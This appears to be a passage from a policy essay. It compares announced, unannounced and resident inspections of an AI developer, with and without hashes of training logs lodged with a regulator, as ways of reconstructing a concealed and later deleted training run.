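Lodged hashes would make the same visit more productive. The three weeks of training would produce 504 hourly hashes, and the inspectors could check within the first hour whether the logs still matched them. They would know about any gap before anyone had prepared an explanation for it. If the logs were intact, the inspectors would know which engineers to question and whose messages to freeze first. The hashes don't cover those messages, which are the most likely place to find out what the researchers intended.

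A resident inspector would have been in the building for the 35 days that the model existed, including the tests. If the inspector had a 1% chance of noticing the model on any given day, the chance of noticing it in that time would be about 30%. The inspector could then test the model, seal a copy and question the researchers while they were still working on it.

The other 70% of the time, the resident inspector would learn of the run in June, like everybody else. The inspector's notes from February might still help, particularly if they included a copy of the list of training jobs that the regulator kept elsewhere as a crude outside record. Without that copy, the inspector would be in much the same position as an unannounced visitor, but would know the staff and systems better.

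If the developer also lodged hashes, the resident inspector could choose runs at random, one in four for example, and test whether their checkpoints matched the descriptions in the log. The developer couldn't remove a run from the log after learning that it had been chosen. These tests would check whether the log was true in the first place, which hashes alone can't do.

| Type of inspection | No hashes lodged outside | Hashes lodged outside |
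|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' notice | Possibly that the chips were busy in February | Dates and size of the run, its code, and when the checkpoints were deleted; little about intent |
| No notice | Anything the developer forgot to remove, perhaps even a copy of the model; nothing if it prepared in the spring | The same facts about the run, plus a better chance of finding messages and unrehearsed accounts that show intent |
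| Permanent inspector | The model itself if the inspector noticed it in time; otherwise notes from February and whatever files remain | The same facts about the run, with a better chance that somebody tested the model before its deletion |

For a finished run, lodging hashes helps inspectors more than making the visit unannounced. An announced visit with hashes could prove that the run took place and show its design, while an unannounced visit without them might prove nothing. A regulator with a small budget should therefore set up the hashes first, since they cost far less than resident inspectors. The order might be different for a run still in progress, because a resident inspector or a surprise visitor could find the model itself.

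None of the six versions would work if the developer had trained the model in a data centre unknown to the regulator, using software that lodged nothing. The resident inspector would have sat at headquarters throughout February and seen an accurate log of everything else. The regulator would have to start from what the former employee could say about where the chips were.
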